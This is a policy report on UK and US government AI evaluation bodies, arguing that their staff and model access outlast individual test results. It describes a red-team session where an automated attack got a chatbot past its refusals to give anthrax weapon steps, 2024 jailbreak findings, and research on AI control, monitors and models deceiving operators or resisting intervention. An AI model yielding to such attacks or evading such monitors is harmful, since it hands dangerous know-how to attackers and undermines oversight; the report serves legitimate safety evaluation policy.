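# Government technical staff and access to AI models as the lasting products of public evaluation programs

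## What public AI evaluation bodies do and what they produce

A public AI evaluation body is a government unit that mainly tests the most capable AI models and advises on the results. The two best known, the UK's AI Security Institute and a small center inside the US Department of Commerce, both date from November 2023. Neither can order a company to change or withhold a model. They have research staff, a set of tests, and agreements to examine companies' models, sometimes before public release. Each test result describes one model, and companies release new models every few months, so funders have reason to ask what remains once the results are out of date.

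A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google DeepMind, or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A developer is a company that trains such models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

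### What an evaluation looks like

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test session at the UK institute. Four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. They asked for the ingredients in several ways, and the chatbot refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The session showed that the model could generate this information and that its safeguards would not stop a persistent attacker. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

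Other evaluations measure ability more directly. In one cyber test, the institute asks models to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish much faster, The New York Times reported.

An evaluation is better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. If the anthrax team had stopped after the first refusals, they would have described the chatbot as well behaved. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the institute's role, says that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities and rules out using them to designate any system "safe". It calls evaluators' underestimation of a system the "evaluation-capability gap" and lists closing that gap among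 the institute's possible research projects.

That paper set four priorities for testing: capabilities that would help someone misuse a model, for instance in cybercrime or weapons acquisition; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of safeguards and security; and loss of control, meaning a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention. The US center's list is narrower. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, commits it to work on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page also assigns the center to assess rival countries' AI systems, including possible backdoors, a task that is not in the British paper.

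### Why governments began in 2023

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, took governments by surprise. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the new institute's founding paper. The institute's stated mission was to minimize further such surprises. The New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that they told him the pace of progress had surprised even them.

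The UK government gave several reasons for doing the testing itself. The companies that built advanced models were running most of the evaluations, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. A government evaluator would be free of commercial pressure. Ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they did not understand. Some tests bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge, so the government believed that only governments could run them.

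The last of these reasons is probably the hardest for a private testing company to answer, since a well-funded company could in principle supply independence and technical skill. But it doesn't apply equally to all evaluation work. The American center leads only unclassified evaluations, and coordinates with the Departments of Defense and Energy, the intelligence agencies and others on evaluation more broadly. For much of its work, the case for a public body has to rest on independence and the need for officials who understand the models.

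### The two main bodies and their names

The British body has had four names. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the government announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. This report uses "the UK institute" for all four stages. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff work inside an ordinary ministry. Its founding paper states that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release a model.

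The US announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which NIST (2025) said would remain within the agency. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In this report, "the US center" refers to the body under all three names.

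Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models, but it regulates the whole EU market for AI. Canada, France and Singapore had comparable bodies by 2024, and Australia opened one in 2026.

The two main bodies have no legal powers, so they depend on developers' consent for anything they cannot get as ordinary users. The most valuable thing developers can grant is pre-deployment access, which lets an outside evaluator test a model before its public release. The AI Security Institute lists this access among its main resources. The US center obtains it through voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering joint research and testing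 before and after release.

The extent of this access is less clear. The UK institute describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety work freely but don't disclose their training methods, though the newspaper's report is a reason not to assume that the researchers have full access.

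### Money and staff

The UK institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times gave "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, which doesn't quite match because the institute also employs policy, operations and strategy teams. The figure of about 100 technical staff is more useful for judging how much testing it can do. Beyond its annual budget, the institute has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and can draw on more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

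On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on testing, research and the development of technical standards. The money was part of the Budget that John Healey, the chancellor, presented four days later. The Treasury gave a lump sum rather than an annual figure, so £66 million remains the best baseline for a year's running costs. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) separately lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, a role closer to incident response than to evaluation.

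The US center gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget. Araujo and colleagues recorded the same amount for 2024/25, so the center's funding has not changed in cash terms while the models it tests have become far more capable. The British budget has grown substantially over the same period. The 2024 comparison listed £100 million for the UK institute until 2030, which would last about a year and a half at the present rate.

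A current headcount for the US center is harder to give because NIST's page for it doesn't list one. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in 2024, but that number is out of date, and the Associated Press has since reported departures. A count of federal employees would also miss some of the people doing the work, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites specialists to come as guest researchers or through collaborations with nonprofits, as well as through federal hiring.

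### Results and capacity

Public AI evaluation bodies produce results and capacity. Results are findings about particular models, in the form of published reports, private briefings to officials, feedback to developers, and scores. Capacity is the staff, tools, relationships and access that let a government carry out new evaluations.

A typical result is the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. That figure was sound at the time, but newer models made it obsolete. The US center has evaluated the same two model families.

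Many results never reach the public. The UK institute shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. ABC News reported that the US center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why.

Capacity takes more varied forms, including software and ready-made tests. The UK institute gives away Inspect, a tool for running evaluations, so that other researchers can build on it. In October 2026, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method), through a partnership with the US center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described its purpose as helping government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry applications. A model's score on DualChem is a result, but the benchmark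 counts as capacity because it can be used again to test other models.

Written methods are also part of capacity. NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on the US center's draft practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much better a person does a task with a model's help than without it. The center has continued to publish advice on testing while withholding its findings about the models it has tested.

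In the anthrax session, a particular chatbot gave dangerous instructions under sustained attack on a particular day. If the developer fixed the flaw, that finding soon stopped being true. The attack algorithm, the four people who knew how to use it, and the working contact with the company were still available after the session.

The distinction changes what a funder is paying for. An official who thinks of the institute as a supplier of reports will ask how many it produced and what each one cost, and will expect a year without funding to mean only the loss of that year's reports. If the lasting products are instead staff and access to models, a year without funding does more damage, because researchers take other jobs, the institute loses touch with its contacts at the companies, and nobody is ready to test the next important model.

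A standing team also lets a government test new models quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The UK institute was the only government organization outside the US with access for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. A government without a standing team could not have hired one, built the tests and negotiated access in that time.

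Outsiders can't easily see the capacity that public money buys. Anyone can read a report and dispute it, but a list of staff and signed agreements doesn't show how much work is being done. Published results are the main evidence that the staff and the access are any good, even if those results age quickly. Members of Congress who vote on the US center's $10 million now have much less of that evidence than they had at the start of 2026.

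## The argument that capacity outlasts test results

The case for paying a standing evaluation team whose findings soon expire has five steps:

1. A test result describes one model, and newer models make it out of date within months.
2. A government can use the same staff, working relationships and access arrangements on the next model.
3. These assets take years to build, and no government can buy them in an emergency.
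4. They are therefore the main return on the money, ahead of the results themselves.
5. This holds whichever forecast of AI progress proves right.

None of the argument's main proponents states all five steps. The list combines partial statements by founders of the UK institute, a former chief scientist, think tanks and a grant-maker, and most of them were arguing for something slightly different.

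### Who argues for it

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, come closest to making the whole argument. Their essay for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, advises governments to hold off on heavy regulation of AI and meanwhile build the ability to regulate it well. They argue that finding scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing workable legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the dangers are unmistakable will probably start too late. They consider hiring the most important part of the work, and want governments to keep a reserve of top experts beyond what current rules require. They value evaluations both for the information they yield about a model and for the practice they give the agency. But their subject is government capacity in general, including reporting rules and protection for whistleblowers, and they don't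 rank the practice above the information.

The idea was present at the start of the British program. TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, a 2023 profile of the investor who chaired the program, described its aim as building capacity inside government for safety research that only industry could then do. A year into the job, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth divided his account under two headings: "First, we built state capacity" and "and now we ship". The first covered researchers, research directors, and an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The second covered the institute's first published test results, the Inspect software and an international scientific report. Putting capacity first fits the argument that it outlasts test results, but Hogarth presented it as a means to the products. Rishi Sunak, who told The New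 York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", based his case for the institute even more on the tests.

In early 2025, when the new Trump administration had to decide what to do with the US center, the policy writer Dean Ball argued for keeping it. In his Hyperdimensional essay *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he pointed to the center's technical talent and its existing agreements with developers for pre-deployment testing. If the administration closed the center, Ball wrote, it would have to recreate the same ability with little or no gap, which he guessed was not worth the effort. He cited none of the center's findings. His statement is the closest of these to a pure capacity argument because it values the center by how much effort it would take to replace.

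The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes privileged access to models as "an enabler for national security and growth" and Britain as one of the world's deepest reserves of AI expertise. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the UK institute's technical staff "its most critical asset". They warn that its access depends on developers' goodwill, which it can no longer take for granted after a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026. They recommend that the institute do more work that doesn't need early access, such as helping British testing companies to grow. If they are right, the three assets can be lost separately, and "capacity" covers both people whom a government employs and access that somebody else can withdraw.

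Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode makes a similar argument for SB 53, a California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans. Many were already doing so voluntarily. In an interview that Qureshi summarizes, Revanur argues that the law is valuable mainly because it builds regulatory capacity in a state that could act quickly if the federal government doesn't.

### How well the steps hold up

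There is good evidence that results date quickly. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. She was probably referring to the length of task a model can complete, since she went on to extrapolate to software jobs that take engineers weeks (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8-fold in a year, while doubling every four months means growing eightfold. In an example Kendall gave, the UK institute had confirmed earlier that month that Anthropic's Mythos could find new security flaws, and by the time she spoke OpenAI had released a model with similar abilities. The finding was still true of Mythos, but ministers could no longer tell from it how many companies had such a model.

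Results also arrive late for some purposes. Wallich, a research manager at a US nonprofit, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that evaluation cycles tend to lag behind deployment.

General findings, however, last longer than scores. When the UK institute tested publicly available models in April 2024, it found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on every safeguard it examined. Two years later, its anthrax team needed an automated attack to get around a newer chatbot's safeguards. The details had changed a great deal, but an official who had learned in 2024 that a determined attacker could defeat these safeguards was still right in 2026. A long series of scores also shows a trend, which no single score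 can.

The claim that capacity takes years to build is weaker than its proponents suggest, and the best evidence against it comes from Hogarth. When he arrived in June 2023, he found one AI researcher in the technology ministry. In his February progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May there were more than 30, and they had already tested a frontier model before its release. A useful team therefore took less than a year to build.

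That year had unusual advantages. The prime minister backed the project, there was £100 million to spend, and almost no other government was hiring. Matt Clifford, who organized the Bletchley summit for Sunak, said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that the quality of the institute's first recruits made it easier to attract more. He also thought it had helped to keep a narrow focus and remove some ordinary public-sector obstacles. A government starting today without those advantages should expect to need more than a year, and even a year would have been far too long when Mythos arrived.

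A government might also borrow capacity instead of building it. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, asks whether philanthropists could build technical institutions like the US center outside government and attach them to the bureaucracy when needed. Watney runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, so the suggestion is a practical one. Winter and Bullock propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in a crisis. Both proposals weaken the claim that governments can't buy capacity at short notice. But outsiders who didn't already hold security clearances couldn't supply the national security knowledge that the British government gave as a reason for testing models itself.

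Physical facilities are also slow and expensive to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US center with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million and a setup cost of $155 million to $275 million. Setup would cost roughly as much as two years of operation. A government that closed such a center and later reopened it would have to pay at least part of the setup cost again.

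People with very different forecasts for AI agree that governments need technical expertise. Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues, who think AI could surpass humans at nearly all tasks within a decade, wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect changes on the scale of electricity or the internet. Both groups wanted governments to build technical expertise to track AI. Both also expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, at which point those benchmarks would no longer distinguish between models. Watney sees "essentially no downside" to a well-funded US center in any AI future, and estimates that one able to carry out the administration's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year.

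Both camps want experts in government, but they haven't agreed on how many, or on what to give up to pay for them. The strength of the argument also depends on the forecast. If progress slowed sharply, test results would stay useful for years and a standing team would matter less. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their policies would be redundant if AI reached a plateau. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, gives a better reason for building capacity under uncertainty. She argues that nobody can forecast which rules for AI will be needed, and that when something unexpected happens, governments tend to use the institutions they already have because that is quicker than creating new ones. On her view, capacity is worth having because forecasts are unreliable, which is a more modest claim than that it is equally useful under all of them.

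### How long staff last: a simple model

The word "durable" needs a number. Staff are the easiest of the three assets to count, and one equation gives a first approximation:

Staff next year = (1 − attrition rate) × staff this year + hires

The attrition rate is the share of staff who leave in a year. The count takes place once a year, just after the new hires arrive. If hiring and attrition stay constant, the team settles at a size where departures equal arrivals. At that size, attrition rate × staff = hires, so:

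Steady-state staff = hires ÷ attrition rate

A cohort is a group of people who join in the same year. Its half-life is the time until half of them have left, which is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − attrition rate). The share of a cohort still present after two years is (1 − attrition rate)². In the steady state, the same share of the whole team has at least two years' service.

Take a body that hires 30 people a year. These attrition rates are illustrative and don't describe either institute:

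| | 25% attrition | 40% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state staff | 120 | 75 |
| Half-life of a cohort | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Share with two or more years' service | 56% | 36% |
| Number with two or more years' service | 68 | 27 |

If hiring stays constant, raising annual attrition from 25% to 40% cuts the team by a little over a third but the number of experienced people by 60%. A minister who looks only at headcount will underestimate the damage. To keep a technical staff of 100, about the size of the UK institute's, an organization must hire 25 people a year at the lower rate and 40 at the higher.

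Now suppose the government freezes hiring for two years and then goes back to 30 hires a year. The figures in parentheses are the numbers of people with at least two years' service.

| | Staff at 25% attrition | Staff at 40% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 120 (68) | 75 (27) |
| After one year of freeze | 90 (68) | 45 (27) |
| After two years of freeze | 68 (68) | 27 (27) |
| One year after hiring resumes | 81 (51) | 46 (16) |
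| Two years after hiring resumes | 90 (38) | 58 (10) |
| Three years after hiring resumes | 98 (45) | 65 (17) |

The hiring freeze does the most damage after it ends. While it lasts, the number of experienced people holds steady, because recent recruits gain experience as fast as longer-serving colleagues leave. Two years after hiring resumes, the experienced group lacks the people who would have joined during the freeze, and at 40% attrition only 10 experienced people remain to train and supervise 48 newer ones. By then the headcount is recovering, and the minister who ordered the freeze may well have left the post.

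Recovery is also slow. If a team hires no faster than before, each year it closes a share of the remaining gap equal to its attrition rate, so a team with low attrition takes longer to regain its old size. At 25% attrition, a team needs about five years to get back to 90% of its former headcount.

The model treats everyone as equally likely to leave, but people on fixed-term contracts tend to go when the contracts end. It also assumes that hiring doesn't depend on who is already there, though Clifford's remark about early recruits suggests it does. If good people attract good people, a team that loses its best researchers will find it harder to hire, and a freeze will do more harm than the table shows. Finally, the model counts everyone who leaves as lost. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a Substack post by tomsmilton, describes researchers from American developers who serve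 a "tour of duty" in the UK institute and can then support British startups. The country keeps some of their expertise, but the government can no longer assign them to an urgent test.

Even so, the model allows a rough comparison with test results. Annual attrition would have to be 75% for half a cohort to leave within six months, so unless turnover is extreme, the staff outlast their findings. The model can't show whether their knowledge stays useful for as long as they stay employed.

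### Objections

Economists call wool and meat joint products because raising sheep yields both. The farmer can't say how much of the feed went into the wool. Evaluation likewise yields both capacity and test results, since researchers learn to test models by testing them, and developers grant access so that the tests can take place. It therefore makes little sense to call capacity the "main" return and the results a secondary one, when no government can build the capacity without producing results. *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), which Geoffrey Irving wrote as he prepared to leave his post as the UK institute's chief scientist, adds a political connection. Irving observed that when officials turn unusual freedom within government into results, "people tend to give you further freedoms", and on this account those freedoms let capacity grow.

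This objection defeats the strongest version of the argument, in which a funder could be indifferent to findings, but a weaker version survives. A single testing session can produce a score that matters for six months and also train a researcher who may stay for years. In the model, each hire provides an average of four years' work at 25% attrition and two and a half at 40%. A government deciding whether to fund next year's tests should therefore count the training as well as the scores.

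Capacity is even harder to judge from outside when the work is secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu describes a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of AI models. The order gave the director of the National Security Agency authority to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Liu argues that without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch errors. Her example concerns an intelligence agency, not the US center, but the same problem applies to any evaluator that stops publishing.

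Outsiders can still check evaluators who work in secret. Liu recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. She wants them to assess the standards, but they could also assess the evaluators. An outside team with security clearances could plant a hidden weakness in a model and see whether the evaluators found it. This would test the staff directly, and the government could publish the result without revealing anything dangerous about a real model.

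Sceptics of public spending will add that "capacity" can excuse a program that finds nothing useful, because any year without findings can be described as preparation. Some of the argument's supporters invite this complaint. Winter and Bullock write that, given what is at stake, a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable if the remaining 5% offered some improvement in how the arrival of very powerful AI turns out. This reasoning would justify a bad team as readily as a good one. It may support a large budget, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide whether a particular institute deserves one.

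The best reply is to ask for evidence that capacity exists before an emergency comes. Watney defines capable institutions as ones that can accomplish the goals they set. Evaluators can show that they meet this standard in ordinary years by reporting how quickly they tested the last important model, or which weaknesses developers fixed after hearing from them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. A new program might reasonably have little to show in its first year, but it should have results soon after, since Hogarth's team was testing models before release within its first year.

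Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that expertise also goes out of date. In May 2024 Hogarth listed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a possible next concern. By 2026 his successors were measuring whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Irving recalls that when the institute began research on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, no developer had such defenses, so the researchers had to invent them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind, which has changed the researchers' task. Watney writes that two or three years ago safety researchers favored including their own field's papers in models' training data, but the emerging view now is that this can teach models to evade safeguards.

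The staff model can include this effect. Suppose 25% of staff leave each year and those who remain lose 20% of the value of what they know. Before new hires, useful expertise then shrinks by 40% a year (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), as fast as headcount does in the high-attrition case. The 20% figure is illustrative, like the others, and the true rate probably varies a lot between skills. Knowledge of a particular benchmark may be worthless within a year, while knowing how anthrax is made, or how to tell a real ability from a lucky guess, will stay useful.

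Regular testing is the obvious way to slow this loss, because people who work on each new generation of models learn the new methods. The reply therefore leads back to joint products, since expertise lasts if people keep using it. If a government held a team in reserve for an emergency, with little to test in the meantime, the team's skills would become outdated even if nobody resigned. Stix raises a related concern that institutions are hard to change once they exist and can constrain later policy as well as help it. If a body kept a mandate designed for the chatbots of 2023 for decades, its durability would be a drawback.

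### Four tests of durability

Whether capacity outlasts test results depends on how well it survives four kinds of disruptive event, and an asset can survive one kind but not another.

The staff model uses headcount, but a team's ability may depend on a few key people. After a research director leaves, an evaluation as fast and thorough as the last would show that the team has the skill, while work that stops or gets noticeably worse would show that it depended on the director. Irving describes the UK institute as having "a deep bench" of talent, and his own departure is a chance to test that claim.

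When a new generation of models arrives, staff should be able to use their tools to produce a useful evaluation of a model much more capable than those they were used to. They need to finish before the next release, because a later evaluation has little practical value. A team that has kept all its staff can still fail to do this if its methods no longer measure what the new models can do.

A quarrel with a developer tests whether access and staff will last. Very few companies train the most capable models, so a public body that loses the cooperation of one of them can't examine a large share of those models until they are released. Access passes the test if it continues through a serious disagreement or resumes soon afterwards. Staff can pass even when access doesn't, provided that they can still do good work on released models. An evaluator can also lose access because of a quarrel or policy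 change in which it has no part. The interruption of British access in 2026, for example, followed a request by the White House to the developers.

A new government can rename an evaluation body, shrink it, redirect it or close it. Renaming matters little if the same people go on testing models under the same agreements, but a body can also keep its name and budget after the people who made it useful have left. Watney hopes for institutions that each administration will inherit and revise instead of tearing down, which requires support from more than one party and staff whom a new administration can't easily remove by accident. According to Ball, virtually everyone at the US center in early 2025 was a probationary employee, a status that mostly covers recent hires and makes dismissal much easier. On the new administration's first day, its personnel office suggested that agencies consider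 firing such employees. The suggestion covered the whole civil service and had nothing to do with AI, but it could have emptied the center.

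## Hiring AI researchers into government, and what they are paid

A public evaluation body has to keep hiring to stay the same size, and it competes with AI developers for recruits. Government personnel rules make this difficult. Competitive recruitment stops ministers and officials from giving jobs to friends, but it is slow. Common pay scales keep salaries consistent across ministries, at levels far below what AI companies offer. Britain has loosened both sets of rules for its institute. The US has given its center a quicker way to hire but still pays its researchers within the ordinary federal limit.

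### The UK institute's route around open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires British departments to recruit civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. A department advertises a post, accepts applications from anyone eligible and judges them against the criteria in the advertisement. The Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers, regulates the system. Departments run most competitions themselves, and the Commission audits them. For posts at director level and above, a commissioner usually chairs the whole process.

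These senior competitions attract many applicants, but outsiders win a minority of the posts. In its annual report for 2024/25, the Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 11,744 applicants for the 166 competitions that commissioners chaired, or about 71 for each. Existing civil servants took 74% of the posts. Most of the jobs were for directors, who need to know how government works, so outsiders would probably win research posts more often. Even so, letting everyone apply doesn't seem to be enough to bring in many new people.

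Speed was the bigger problem in hiring AI researchers. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the institute's approach to the regulator in 2024. The people the institute wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields, and they were used to going from application to onboarding in about a week at other employers.

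The 2010 act allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments (loans of staff from another employer) and highly specialist skills. Departments can make many of these appointments themselves, usually for up to two years. They need the Commission's approval in advance for any post that is at director level or pays at least a director's minimum salary. The institute pays some research engineers as much as directors, so under the normal procedure it would have to write a case to the Commission for each of them and wait for an answer, while a developer could make an offer without that step.

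The Commission solved this with a "class approval", which covers a type of appointment before the department knows whom it will appoint. The institute and the Commission agreed on the kinds of role and on how the institute would choose people, including technical and behavioral interviews. The institute could then hire within those terms without seeking approval for each person, as long as it reported its appointments afterwards. The Commission began with a small number of hires, watched how the institute used them, and later allowed the department more.

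By 2025 this route had become an important source of senior staff. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments across government from April to September of that year, 15 of which were to the institute. They included its head of alignment, its chief information security officer and several research and software engineers. The list omits anyone whose name the government kept confidential, so the real number may be higher. At that pace the institute would hire 30 people a year by this route alone, which is a lot for a body with about 100 technical staff.

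All 15 appointments were temporary and ran for 24 months. If everyone left when their term ended, hiring 30 people a year would sustain a group of only 60. To keep someone longer, the institute can ask the Commission for an extension, use a separate exception to make suitable temporary staff permanent, or hold an open competition, which the person might not win. The faster route into government therefore postpones some of the paperwork until about the time a researcher has learned the job.

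Temporary appointment is also an awkward legal category for these hires. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), a temporary appointment is justified by an urgent or short-term need and doesn't require unusual skills. The review adds that departments should use one only while a full competition is impossible or impracticable. The institute could easily argue urgency when it was new and growing quickly. That is harder after three years, although specialists are still in short supply. A permanent institute that hires this way relies on the regulator's continued agreement.

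Such hiring can attract political attention. After Labour took office in July 2024, public interest in several civil service appointments by exception led the Commission to review the 550 that departments across government had made on their own authority that July and August. The Commission was largely satisfied, but it criticized some departments for requesting the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner.

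The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry, was among the departments facing questions. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gave 13 appointments by exception in July and three in August, up to the 30th. It said many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service didn't then have. Departments together made 6,977 of their 98,328 appointments by exception in 2023/24, or about 7%.

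Despite the controversy, by January 2026 the Commission had expanded the institute's pilot and extended the approach to other organizations, which it didn't name. The institute was the only body on the 2025 list using this route to make its own temporary hires. The other 18 entries, from the Foreign Office, the competition regulator and elsewhere, were all secondments. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that the government had scrapped the department that founded the institute. The Commission had granted the allowance to that department, so the institute's new parent presumably must take over the arrangement or negotiate its own.

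Less paperwork hasn't meant less testing of candidates. The institute's 2026 advertisement for its AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, the group that attacks models' safeguards, sets out six stages:

1. An initial assessment of the application.
2. A screening call.
3. A research interview.
4. A technical assessment.
5. A behavioral interview.
6. A final interview with senior leaders.

Even a well-organized employer would struggle to complete these steps in a week, and security checks follow. The AI Security Institute can save time by finding candidates before it has a vacancy. In October 2026, its job board had eight listings, and at least four were calls for expressions of interest, including one for a research director.

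A 2025 advertisement from the AI Security Institute said that it recruited by fair and open competition, but the red team's advertisement a year later left that sentence out. This is only a hint that exceptions have become more common, because neither advertisement gives the legal route for a particular hire.

### Nationality and security vetting

The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence in Britain. The looser rules for technical staff may be surprising, since they work more closely with dangerous model capabilities.

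Security vetting further limits who can be hired. Every recruit to the AI Security Institute's red team needs a criminal record check and baseline clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Some jobs need Security Clearance, the next level up, and a few need Developed Vetting, the most intrusive. Candidates for each level must have lived in Britain long enough for investigators to examine their history there. The careers page gives guidelines of at least two years for the first two levels and at least ten for Developed Vetting, but particular jobs can be stricter. In July 2026 the institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement required Security Clearance and, normally, five years of residence in Britain.

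A talented engineer from San Francisco could therefore get a visa and join the red team, but would have to wait years for some other posts. The restriction is tightest on the chemistry and biology team. A 2025 advertisement for a scientist there, listed on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*, required the ability to pass Developed Vetting, which it described as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

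The institute therefore has the fewest potential recruits for weapons testing, the work in which a public body is hardest to replace. Higher pay would attract more British biologists with the right background, but it couldn't shorten the residency requirement for anyone else. If a key member of the chemistry and biology team resigned, the institute would probably take longer to replace that person than to replace a software engineer on the red team.

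### How the US center hires

In ordinary federal hiring, an agency posts a vacancy on the USAJOBS website, and personnel staff check whether applicants meet the minimum qualifications. They then rate the candidates, give preference to military veterans, and send the hiring manager a list to choose from. An agency with "direct-hire authority" can skip the rating and the veterans' preference, though it must still advertise the job. The government grants this authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need.

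In February 2026, the center advertised under direct-hire authority for people to evaluate American and foreign models, citing a severe shortage of candidates (NIST, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). The notice was open for 20 days. Candidates needed a year of experience in work such as machine learning research or building software systems, and more for the senior grade. Because NIST classifies the job as information technology, they also had to show competence in attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving.

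NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes an earlier vacancy for an AI research scientist, officially an "IT Specialist", in Washington or San Francisco. Applications opened on December 4, 2025, and closed on December 29. NIST released its page about the vacancy on December 19, so anyone who learned of it there had ten days, over Christmas, to apply. Résumés could not exceed two pages, and reviewers would ignore anything after the second, so an academic with many publications would have to leave most of them out. To get credit for their experience, applicants also had to state the hours they worked per week in each previous job.

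The post also required US citizenship, which excluded the many foreign nationals at American AI companies and universities. The UK institute could hire them for most technical jobs. The center's guest researcher arrangements may be more flexible. A sister laboratory at NIST prefers US citizens for its research associate positions but encourages all qualified people to express interest. Associates can contribute expertise without becoming federal employees, but because they aren't employees, the center has a weaker claim on their time.

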